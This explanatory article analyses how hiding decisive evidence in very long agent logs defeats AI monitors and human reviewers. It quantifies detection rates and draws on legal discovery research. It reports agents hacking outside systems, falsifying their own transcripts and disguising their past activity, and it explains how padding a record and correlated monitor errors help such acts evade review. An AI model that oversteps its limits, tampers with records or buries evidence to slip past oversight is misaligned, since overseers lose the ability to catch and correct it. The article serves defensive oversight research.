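# Burying decisive evidence in volume as an attack on AI-assisted oversight

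## What does it mean to bury evidence in volume?

Burying evidence in volume means hiding important evidence among so much plausible material that the person or system checking it never reaches the evidence or fails to recognise it. Lawyers call it a document dump when one side asks for certain papers and the other hands over a mass of them, much of it irrelevant or unsorted. People and AI models that check the work of other AI systems now have the same problem, because those systems produce records far longer than anyone can read.

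An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own by running commands and reading the results. Suppose one spends a week on a company's servers and logs a million steps. In one step it copies the customer database to an outside address. In the rest it opens files, runs tests and installs packages, as it should. The company has the full log, and the log is accurate. The company wants to know by Monday whether to let the agent continue, but a person who spent ten seconds on each step would need about 2,800 hours, or about seventy working weeks, to read it all.

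The example has all the parts of the attack. The decisive item is the one document, message or action that would change the reviewer's conclusion if the reviewer saw and understood it. It is surrounded by a mass of plausible material, and the two together make up the record, which is everything the reviewer has to examine. The reviewer, human or machine, has limited capacity, and somebody makes a decision based on what the reviewer saw. With unlimited time, the reviewer would read the whole record, and the volume would not hide the decisive item.

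Records on this scale already exist. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examines a July 2026 incident in which agents run by OpenAI hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to go through and six days on OpenAI's premises. Most were very long transcripts, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read).

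Burying evidence in volume leaves the record complete, so the party that produced it can truthfully say that it disclosed everything. Deletion, encryption and lying damage the record by removing the item, making it unreadable or replacing it with a false account, and an investigator may later be able to point to the gap, the locked file or the false statement. Some agents tried to cover their tracks in 2026 by tampering with the record. The agents that METR studied worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts, and roughly 7% of the transcripts contained some faked entries, all of them small-scale. AISI's *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an agent that edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. A reviewer with an untouched copy of the record could expose either kind of tampering by comparing the two versions,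 but that comparison would not reveal a buried item because burying changes nothing in the record.

Buried evidence still exists, so a better search can find it later. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found that an early version of one model had broken into other organisations' systems in January. The transcripts had survived, but the search came seven months after the incident, too late to prevent whatever the model had done.

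### Where volume acts in a review

In a typical AI-assisted review, someone collects the record, an AI model or a ranking program makes a first pass and flags some items, a person or a stronger model checks those items, and somebody makes a decision. When the review oversees AI agents, the first reader is usually a monitor, an AI model that reads another system's actions or output and raises alerts. The monitor reads a trajectory, which is the full sequence of an agent's steps on one task, including its tool calls and their results. Lawyers use a similar process called technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software ranks or classifies documents, usually after learning from human decisions.

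The January incident came out of a review of this kind. Anthropic was looking for cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had been told they had no internet access but had reached the real internet and attacked real systems. Its widest search scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search confirmed four incidents across seven test runs and found no others as severe.

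A review can fail before anyone starts reading, because reviewers rarely see the whole record. Lawyers cut it down by date, by search term or by whose files the documents came from. In *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2018) point out that this culling limits what any later stage can find, and that quality checks too often cover only the documents that survived it. Anthropic's earlier, narrower scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the January incident. Anthropic had relied on an AI-run search to pick out the tests that might have had internet access, and the search missed a set of tests that included the incident. METR began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and got the broader collection only after raising doubts about completeness.

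Sampling has a similar weakness. A reviewer who opens a random 1% of the million-step log has a 1% chance of opening the step that matters. Sometimes nobody is reading at all, as when AISI ran 122 tests with no monitor watching them as they happened. Unusual traffic leaving the network alerted its staff, and AISI eventually counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. It has since scanned around 40,000 older transcripts, close to four million messages, for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

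When software ranks the record, it may place the decisive item too low for reviewers to reach. Continuous active learning (CAL) is a form of TAR that retrains after each batch of human decisions and always offers the documents most likely to be relevant next. One simple stopping rule, which Grossman and Cormack recommend and have found effective, ends the review once the irrelevant documents outnumber the relevant ones by more than 1,000. But the rule seems best suited to relevant documents that resemble one another, and the review may end before anyone sees a decisive item that looks like nothing else in the record.

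A reviewer who reaches the item may still overlook it among distractors, material that resembles it and competes for the reader's attention. In the example, the copying of the database might be one transfer among hundreds of legitimate backups. Length by itself also seems to hurt AI readers. *Classifier context rot* reports that frontier models miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts. A reviewer can also misjudge what it sees. Anthropic tried a new set of monitors on its incidents and found that they would have missed the most serious one. Volume was not the cause in that case. The monitor saw the harmful actions but took them for harmless ones, because it was persuaded by the reviewed model's repeated reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

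Summaries make long records easier to review, but they can leave out the decisive evidence. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a system from early 2025 in which a model condenses each interaction from as much as hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. It then summarises hundreds of those summaries into a report, typically on a single user. Staff compared the lower-level summaries with the originals and judged 98% of them complete enough for deciding whether harm had occurred. That is a good result, but summaries could pass with minor omissions, and a reviewer who doesn't yet know which step in a million matters can mistake its omission for a minor one. The summaries can also add up to another long record. The AI agents that METR used to analyse its transcripts wrote well over a thousand pages, which often failed to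 highlight the most important findings.

The last place evidence can be buried is the alert queue. Review capacity is the number of flagged items that people or stronger models can examine in the time available. When flags exceed that capacity, a correct alert may go unread or get only a glance. Something like this happened before 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for the United States. In November, his father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria, which passed the warning to the National Counterterrorism Center. KPBS (2010) reported that the center had a staff of only dozens to process thousands of names a day. The government had Abdulmutallab in its database of known and suspected terrorists but never moved him to the watchlist.

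### One decisive item, or many harmless ones

No single document in the files gave away the airliner plot, so the problem was more than a queue that had grown too long. The White House (2010) review of the failure found that the government had held enough information to identify the plotter, most of it gathered between mid-October and late December. It included his father's worry about extremist influence and a planned trip to Yemen, reports on al-Qaeda's branch in the region, and reports on an individual whom officials only later took to be Abdulmutallab. The information was "fragmentary and embedded in a large volume of other data". Analysts at two agencies had access to it, and their duties overlapped deliberately so that one agency could catch what the other missed, but neither put it together. According to the review, analysts could not have predicted the attack from the father's report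 alone. An analyst who read every document carefully, but considered each one separately, might therefore have raised no alarm.

In the spread-out form of the problem, the evidence lies across many items, each harmless or ambiguous when read alone. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a model to click a button on a website. The person may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, a scheme that cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A reviewer can't tell which from one request, but might from a large number of them. A classifier that scores each interaction separately is likely to miss the pattern, which is a main reason the team turned to summaries of summaries.

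A remedy for one of the two forms can fail against the other. Summarizing a month of activity in a page can reveal a pattern but is likely to leave out a single step. Reading each item closely helps catch that step, but the reader can miss the pattern.

A single item may not often be decisive. The former US magistrate judge Facciola writes in *Let's trash 'data dump' litigation ploys* that in nearly fifty years as a lawyer and judge he has never seen a smoking gun, a single paper that made the difference between winning and losing. A handful of documents usually decides a case. If agents' logs are similar, a reviewer gets several chances to notice a problem. In the worst of the incidents that Anthropic examined, for example, the model released malicious software after a long series of preparatory steps, any of which might have made a reviewer look closer. But Facciola is writing about proving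 a case, where a document is evidence of something that happened elsewhere. An item in an agent's log can be the act itself, and copying a database may take one command. Burying a single decisive item therefore probably matters more for agents than it does in court.

Nobody arranged the volume in the airliner case, and the agents' transcripts of 2026 were long because the agents had worked for a long time. Anthropic states that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the four incidents. Intent doesn't change how long a reviewer needs to read a million steps, but it does affect what those steps contain. Accidental volume obscures important and trivial items alike, whereas someone who buries an item on purpose can surround it with similar material and keep adding more. A person or an agent could also add nothing and rely on an already crowded record to hide the item, which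 a reviewer would find very hard to tell from honest work. These incidents therefore show that volume is a hazard, but they provide much less evidence about whether agents would use it as a tactic.

### Recall, precision and richness

Research on document search uses three measures to describe how well a review has done and how hard its task was. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the review found. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. Richness, also called prevalence, is the share of the whole record that is relevant. If a record holds 100,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and a review flags 2,000 documents, 700 of them relevant, then recall is 70%, precision is 35%, and richness is 1%.

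| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Richness | 1,000 relevant ÷ 100,000 in the record | 1% |
| Recall | 700 found ÷ 1,000 relevant | 70% |
| Precision | 700 relevant ÷ 2,000 flagged | 35% |

Adding irrelevant material lowers richness and usually lowers precision too, because more harmless items produce more false alarms. Richness varies enormously between fields. According to Grossman and Cormack, irrelevant documents in legal reviews often outnumber relevant ones by ten to one even after culling, which puts richness at about 9%. Anthropic's search found seven relevant runs in 481 million transcripts, or one in about 69 million. Its first stage flagged more than a million transcripts for each of those runs. No human team could have reviewed the flagged transcripts at such low precision, and the search was feasible only because a second AI reader did.

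Recall is harder to measure than it looks in the table. Nobody can compute it for that search, because doing so requires knowing how many incidents exist, including any the search missed. Relevance is also partly a matter of judgement. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if two competent reviewers each pick out 100 relevant documents from the same collection, they will agree on only about 67 of them.

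Another problem with using recall here is that it gives every relevant item equal weight. The review in the table missed 300 relevant documents. If the decisive one was among them, finding the other 700 may have been worth very little. A recall of 70% means a 70% chance of finding the decisive document only if that document is as easy to find as the rest, and someone who buries it is trying to make it harder to find.

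### Why litigation is a useful comparison

Civil litigation has dealt with evidence buried in volume for decades. The law obliges each party to give its opponent all responsive documents, meaning those that fall within the opponent's requests, and the collections run to hundreds of thousands or millions of documents. The costs favour the side that sends too much. The Sedona Conference, a US legal research institute, once estimated that storing a gigabyte of data cost under $1, while having lawyers review it cost more than $30,000. Researchers have measured how much reviewers miss, and courts have made rules about how parties must search and what they may hand over. The oversight of AI agents has few such measurements or rules so far.

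The comparison with legal discovery has limits. US federal rules require a reasonable search, not a perfect one, as Roitblat (2021) stresses, and they direct courts to keep proceedings quick and inexpensive as well as just. A legal team that misses three in ten responsive documents may still have done its job, especially if the missing ones repeat what is in the others, but a monitor has failed if it misses the one step in which an agent copied the customer database. Many of the recall figures also come from parties searching their own files to answer an opponent's request, and nobody had arranged those files to defeat the search. Recall may well be lower in a record that someone has padded on purpose.

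## How does the chance of catching one item fall as the record grows?

How much harm padding does depends on how the reviewer chooses what to read. If the reviewer opens items at random, making the record ten times as long cuts the chance of finding the decisive item to a tenth of what it was. The chance falls much less for a reviewer who works down a good ranking. This section returns to the agent's log of a million steps, one of them decisive, and assumes for now that a reviewer who opens that step will recognise it.

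### Reading at random

If the reviewer opens n of the N items in the record at random, each item is equally likely to be picked, so the chance of catching the decisive one is n/N. Sampling 10,000 steps from the million-step log gives a 1% chance, and a 95% chance would require opening 950,000. If the log grows to ten million steps and the reviewer still has time for only 10,000, the chance drops to 0.1%.

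The search gets easier if there are more decisive items. If the record holds k of them and any one would be enough, the sample misses each with probability 1 − n/N and misses all of them with probability of about (1 − n/N)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 1 − (1 − n/N)^k. With a 1% sample and 100 decisive items, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and it takes about 300 items to reach 95%. Random sampling is therefore a very bad way to find something an agent did only once, though it is a good way to learn whether the agent does something often.

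The formula overestimates the chance of catching spread-out evidence, because a reviewer may need to see several pieces to recognize the pattern. With 100 pieces in the record, a 1% sample has a 26% chance of containing at least two of them and an 8% chance of containing at least three.

### When the alert queue overflows

A monitor that reads every step avoids the sampling problem, but it raises false alarms. Suppose it flags a decisive step 95% of the time (its hit rate) and a harmless step 0.1% of the time. Over a million steps it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and, most likely, one real one. Write h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate and r for richness, here one in a million. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that any given alert is real is

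h × r ÷ (h × r + f × (1 − r))

which comes to about 0.095%, or less than one alert in a thousand. A perfect hit rate would raise this only to 0.1%, whereas a false-alarm rate ten times lower would raise it to 0.94%. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning in 2000 to software that looks for break-ins on computer systems. On reasonable assumptions, he showed, the false-alarm rate is what limits such software.

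A team that can check all 1,000 alerts still catches the decisive step 95% of the time. If it can check only 500 and takes them in random order, the chance is 0.95 × 500 ÷ 1,001, or about 47%. At ten million steps, there are 10,000 false alarms and the chance falls to about 5%. With that limit of 500, padding has no effect until the record reaches about half a million steps, because the team can check every alert up to that point. After that, each doubling of the record halves the chance, as in random sampling.

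A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is an optimistic assumption. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) put most machine-learning detectors of computer intrusions at around one false alarm per hundred harmless events (1%), with rare exceptions reaching 0.1%. At 1%, the million-step log produces 10,000 false alarms, and checking 500 alarms at random catches the decisive step only 5% of the time.

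Monitors can also raise more false alarms than they are set to allow. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors that watch AI-controlled robots and can interrupt a run that seems to be failing. One monitor, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, had a rate of about 7% on new runs of two robot-control models. The interruptions would have done more good than harm only at false-alarm rates below about 1% for one model and 0.5% for the other.

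Misuse makes up a much larger share of a benchmark than of ordinary use, so a monitor that looks precise in testing may overwhelm its users with false alarms in deployment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore reports the share of harmful trajectories that a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of the harmless ones. This makes monitors comparable, but flagging 10% of a million harmless trajectories would still produce 100,000 false alarms.

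### Checking the most suspicious items first

Many monitors give each item a suspicion score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A team that then checks alerts in random order ignores the scores. It could instead check the alerts with the highest scores first.

A simple model shows roughly how much this helps. In the model, the scores of harmless items follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the decisive item's score follows the same curve centred on d instead. The value of d measures how well the monitor tells the two kinds of item apart. A team with time for C checks works down the list to a cut-off score t, which about C of the N harmless items exceed. If Φ(t) is the share of the harmless items' bell curve below t, then N × (1 − Φ(t)) = C. The team catches the decisive item if its score is above t, which has probability Φ(d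 − t).

With a separation of 4 and 500 checks, the team can check the top 0.05% of one million items, which puts the cut-off at 3.29 and the chance of catching the item at Φ(0.71), or 76%. At ten million items, the cut-off rises to 3.89 and the chance falls to 54%. At a hundred million, the cut-off is 4.42 and the chance is 34%.

| How the team spends 500 checks | 1 million items | 10 million | 100 million |
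|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, no monitor | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| Random alerts (95% hit rate, 0.1% false alarms) | 47% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Top of the ranking, separation 2.3 | 17% | 6% | 2% |
| Top of the ranking, separation 3.3 | 50% | 27% | 13% |
| Top of the ranking, separation 4 | 76% | 54% | 34% |
| Top of the ranking, separation 4.7 | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The last row is the fairest comparison with random alerts, because a monitor with a 95% hit rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate has a separation of 4.7 in this model. Sorting the monitor's alerts raises the chance of catching the item from 47% to 93% at one million items, and from 0.5% to 62% at a hundred million, with no extra checking.

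In a random queue, each added false alarm is as likely to be checked as the decisive item. In a ranking, an added item matters only if it scores higher than the decisive item, and very few harmless items do. The tail of the bell curve thins out so fast that ten times as many items raise the cut-off by only about half a standard deviation. The chance of detection falls to one half when the cut-off reaches the separation, d. With 500 checks, that takes about 370,000 items at a separation of 3, about 16 million at 4, and about 1.7 billion at 5, so a modest improvement in the monitor can offset a very large amount of padding.

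Current monitors may fall short of a separation of 4. Monitors are commonly measured by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. In the normal model, the AUC for a separation of d is Φ(d ÷ √2), so a separation of 4 needs an AUC of 0.998. Pramod and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95 on harmful requests that a user had split into innocent-looking parts, and 0.99 on harmful instructions planted in material that the agent read. These are separations of about 2.3 and 3.3, the third and fourth rows of the table.

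The model may also overstate how well ranking works. When a team checks 500 items out of a hundred million, the result depends on how high the most suspicious five in every million harmless items score, and a benchmark of some 6,200 trajectories, like the one just described, is too small to show that. Real scores can also be coarse, like those of Pramod and colleagues, who use a scale from 1 to 10 and average several readings. If a thousand harmless items tie with the decisive one at the top of the scale, the team has to choose among them at random.

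Close distractors are a bigger threat to ranking than plain bulk. Suppose 10,000 harmless items have scores drawn from the same distribution as the decisive item's. Its rank among them is then random, and 500 checks catch it at most about 5% of the time, even if the rest of the record is short. By this estimate, ten thousand good look-alikes hide an item better than a hundred million ordinary log entries. If the monitor misclassifies the decisive item as harmless, as the new monitors did with the worst of Anthropic's incidents, the item ranks far down the list however long the record is.

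Experience in medicine suggests that alert scores carry useful information. In the system described in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), the share of alerts that were true rose from 25% among weaker alerts to 66% among stronger ones. The paper also cites literature reporting that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

Ranking also requires scores that are comparable across the whole record. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who watched for unusual events across millions of data streams. Their software could rank points within one stream but had no standard way to rank them across streams. The reviewers grew tired and missed important events, especially in smaller regions. On a day with few alerts, they couldn't tell whether nothing was happening or the system was badly calibrated. An agent's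 log mixes shell commands, emails and code, so a monitor that scores each kind of step differently could have the same problem.

### Adding more monitors

Adding a second monitor can lower the chance of catching the decisive step. If two monitors each miss 5% of decisive steps, and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.25%. But a team that accepts an alert from either one gets twice as many false alarms. If the team checks 500 randomly chosen alerts from a million-step record, its chance of catching the decisive step falls from 47% with one monitor to 25% with two.

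If the two monitors are truly independent and the team checks only the steps that both flag, the hit rate drops to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, while false alarms drop to about one per million steps. A hundred million steps would then produce only about 100 false alarms. The team could check them all, so padding on this scale would hardly lower the chance of catching the item.

But AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three frontier models from different companies judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. If two monitors' false alarms have correlation ρ, both flag the same harmless item with probability f² + ρ × f × (1 − f). If ρ were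 0.56, the two monitors above would share about 560 false alarms per million steps instead of one. At ten million steps, the shared queue would hold about 5,600 false alarms. The chance of catching the decisive step with 500 random checks would then be 8%, compared with 90% for independent monitors.

This can be expressed as an effective number of judges, which for a panel of n is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ). The three frontier models amount to 1.4 effective judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they amounted to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. At the correlation Kohli measured, a panel of any size would amount to at most about 2.6 effective judges. Human annotators scored 4.0 to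 5.8 on the same measure.

Even so, correlated monitors help a team that ranks items. If the team averages the scores of several monitors, the separation is multiplied by the square root of their effective number. Three independent monitors, each with a separation of 4, would have a combined separation of 6.9 and catch the decisive item among a hundred million 99% of the time. If correlation reduced their effective number to 1.4, the combined separation would be about 4.8 and they would catch it 63% of the time, compared with 34% for one monitor.

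Switching to a different company's model may help little. Hossain and colleagues found error correlations of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between models from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found substantially higher correlation within a developer. It also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as capability grows. Adding weaker models to a group of strong ones can therefore be useful. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, although a vote among three frontier models alone was still slightly more accurate. All these tests concerned judging answers, so monitors searching logs might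 share more or fewer of their errors.

### What padding costs each side

If the reviewer checks alerts at random, an attacker has to double the record to halve the chance of detection. If the reviewer uses a ranking with a separation of 4, halving the chance from 76% to 38% requires increasing the record from one million items to about 60 million. But much of that material may cost almost nothing to add, because an agent can print the contents of a whole directory into the log with a single command. If a model has to write the padding, the defender has an advantage, because providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input tokens.

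Human time is the scarcer resource. To keep the chance of catching the item at 76% while the record grows from one million items to a hundred million, the team would have to check 50,000 items instead of 500. At five minutes each, that is about 4,200 hours instead of 42. Raising the monitor's separation from 4 to 5.1 would also keep the chance at 76%, with only the original 500 checks. A second AI reader, like the one in Anthropic's transcript search, avoids the limit on human time, but it also misses items, and they may be the same ones the first reader misses.

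A reviewer may also reasonably decide to stop reading. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to missed errors. Checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above κ ÷ (c − R), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, c is the time lost if it is missed, and R is the time needed to repair it. If finding an error takes five minutes, missing it wastes ten hours, and repairing it takes ten minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%.

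The same reasoning applies to the agent's log. Reading 1,000 steps at ten seconds each takes 2.8 hours and has a 0.1% chance of finding the decisive step. That is worth doing only if finding it would save more than about 2,800 hours of work. With ten times as much padding, finding it would have to save more than about 28,000 hours. Padding can therefore lead a sensible reviewer to stop reading without deceiving anyone about what the record contains.

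### The person who makes the last check

A person often makes the final judgement. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the 86 deployed agent systems they studied relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). It therefore matters a great deal whether we can assume that a reviewer who opens the decisive item will recognise it. Experiments on visual search suggest that people get worse at recognising things that rarely appear.

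People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with a task resembling airport baggage screening. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the images, 16% of those that appeared in a tenth, and 30% of those that appeared in one image out of a hundred. A queue of 500 alerts with only one real alert has a prevalence of 0.2%. In a phone game about baggage screening, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

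Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during normal work, where cancer was rare, than in the later session.

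If similar figures held for alerts, they would greatly reduce the best detection rates above. A ranking that puts the decisive item in front of a person 76% of the time gives a 53% chance of detection if the person misses 30% of real alerts, and 21% if the person recognises only 27% of them. Shortening the queue from 500 checks to 50 would make real alerts less rare, at one in 50, but it would also lower the chance that the real alert reaches the person from 76% to 54%.

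Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rarer, people's ability to tell them from other things (the separation d of the ranking model) showed no reliable change, but people demanded more evidence before saying that a target was there. This shift in threshold was larger when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Reviewers of agents' logs seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate this shift for them. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and few studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

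Part of the effect may be haste. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, 20 young adults looked for tools among pictures of other objects. When tools appeared in 2% of the displays, people who could not change their answers missed 31% of them. People who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed 10%, the same share they missed when tools appeared in 10% of the displays. They had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly. Someone who spends minutes on each alert and can reopen it should make fewer such errors. Haste is probably not the whole explanation, because the mammography result came from radiologists doing their normal clinical work.

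The effect has been hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms.

Most of this research concerns pictures, and reading a log is a different task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies in which people missed small but consequential errors in wordy displays of an agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. The studies didn't vary how rare the errors were, so they can't separate the effect of rarity from that of length.

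AI reviewers may also check less when they expect fewer errors. Lijo had a Claude model check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. No wrong figure got through when the instructions gave the true error rate, but when they put it at 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. The model corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through because it checked too little. This was a small experiment on one model, with the costs of checking written into its instructions, and it did not test whether a model grows less careful after a long run of harmless items.

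## How much do human and machine reviewers find?

The reviewer's hit rate in the calculations so far was an assumption. Lawyers and information scientists have measured actual hit rates in legal document review for forty years. Average recall, the share of relevant documents found, ranges in their studies from about 20% for keyword searches in the 1980s to nearly 90% for a generative AI tool in 2026. The figures depend heavily on who decides which documents are relevant.

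### Keyword searches

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for chosen words. It held just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company was using to defend itself in a large lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searching until they stated in writing that they were satisfied. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request, and that they regarded all of that 75% as essential to the defence.

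Blair and Maron then looked for documents that the searches had missed. Relevant documents were too rare for a sample of the whole collection to be much use, so they sampled groups of documents that seemed likely to contain some. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside their search results. Across the 40 requests for which Blair and Maron calculated recall, it averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. True recall may have been lower, because the estimate left out relevant documents outside the sampled groups.

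The lawyers believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. They had little reason to doubt it, because most of what they read was useful (precision averaged 79%). *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) adds that the lawyers and paralegals had spent a year choosing the documents for the system themselves. They had therefore already seen every document they failed to find. They remembered roughly what the documents were about, but not the words in them.

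The searchers missed many of the relevant documents because of the words they searched for. The lawsuit partly concerned an accident, so they looked for "accident" along with relevant names. Other documents called it an "event", a "problem" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. People who were critical of what had happened tended to write "accident", while those who were involved and perhaps to blame preferred phrases like "unfortunate situation". The most incriminating documents may therefore have been among the hardest to find, although nobody had written them with a search program in mind. In another case, Blair and Maron found five different names for one piece of equipment. They gave up after more than 40 hours of searching and had no reason to think they had found every name.

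Volume made the problem worse, even though nobody had to read the extra documents. In a small file, a search for one word returns a list short enough to read. In this large file, many single words returned more than 10,000 documents. The searchers added words to shorten the list, but each added word also excluded some relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrate the loss with a calculation. A one-word search finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of the word and the document contains it. If each of these two conditions has a 70% chance of being met, the search finds 49% of the relevant documents. A search that requires five such words finds 0.7^10 of them, or less than 3%. The calculation treats the words as independent, which probably exaggerates the loss, and a searcher can run many searches. But the effect helps explain why earlier tests on collections of a few hundred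 documents had given much better results.

Gerard Salton, who had run some of those earlier tests, objected to the study in 1986. According to *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), he argued that the searchers could have raised recall by accepting lower precision, either by searching more broadly or by having the program rank its results. He also thought the level of performance was typical of working systems, and even high.

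Blair and Maron published a point-by-point reply in 1990, and Blair reported further results in a later article. None of STAIRS's five formulas for ranking documents produced an order that correlated significantly with the lawyers' judgements, and the program could rank only lists of 200 documents or fewer. Its thesaurus, which an engineer had spent 18 months building, found no relevant documents that ordinary searches had missed. Blair concluded that 20% was a best case, since most searchers know their documents less well than these did.

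Blair seems to be right about STAIRS, but Salton was right that better ranking could raise recall. Later programs use reviewers' decisions to learn how to rank the whole collection.

### People who read everything

In 2010, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot tested the method many lawyers regarded as safest, reading every document, by repeating part of a finished review. Verizon had given documents to the US Department of Justice, which was examining its purchase of the telephone company MCI. Two teams of professional reviewers independently read a random sample of 5,000 documents. By Grossman and Cormack's account, the teams found 49% and 53% of the documents that the original reviewers had marked as responsive. Their precision was about 20% and 18%, so the original reviewers had rejected roughly four in five of the documents they picked.

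These figures measure disagreement more than error, because nobody knew whether the original review was right. A senior Verizon lawyer later settled the 1,487 cases in which the two teams disagreed. Grossman and Cormack recalculated the results, assuming that the lawyer was right in those cases and that the teams were right wherever they agreed. Recall rose to 77% and 84%, although the teams' decisions had not changed. This second measure is generous because it doesn't count relevant documents that both teams missed.

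Two companies also classified the documents with software. Measured against the original review, their recall was 46% and 53%, about the same as the human teams', and their precision was 27% and 30%, somewhat better than the human teams'. Grossman and Cormack considered the comparison inconclusive because the original review was an uncertain standard.

### Software that learns from reviewers

Technology-assisted review software learns from a reviewer's decisions which words make a document likely to be relevant and scores every unread document, so nobody has to guess the right words in advance. Simpler versions learn once, from a starting set of documents, whereas continuous active learning keeps updating the scores as the reviewer works. Once a reviewer marks one memo about an "unfortunate situation" as relevant, other memos with that phrase get higher scores.

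Grossman and Cormack compared software-assisted review with having people read every document, using data from the 2009 round of TREC, a series of search-technology trials run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The collection held 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Two teams used software to answer five mock document requests from lawyers. The company H5 wrote many narrow searches, each meant to catch a few documents with hardly any errors. The University of Waterloo combined ordinary searching with active learning, using software its researchers first developed to filter spam.

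For the manual review, law students or professional reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Grossman and Cormack then estimated what these readers would have found in the whole collection. The teams could appeal the readers' decisions to a senior lawyer.

| Subject of the request | Software recall | Software precision | Manual recall | Manual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
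| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 91.2% | 75.6% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 88.4% | 79.9% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 69.2% | 25.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 90.7% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 84.7% | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The software-assisted reviews had far better precision on average. Their lead in average recall was not statistically significant, because it came almost entirely from two requests. On the other three, the two methods' recall was too similar to tell apart. Professional readers found 25% of the relevant documents on financial forecasts and 37% of those on document destruction. Professionals also handled the football request and found 79%, so the difficulty of the subject may have mattered more than the readers' experience.

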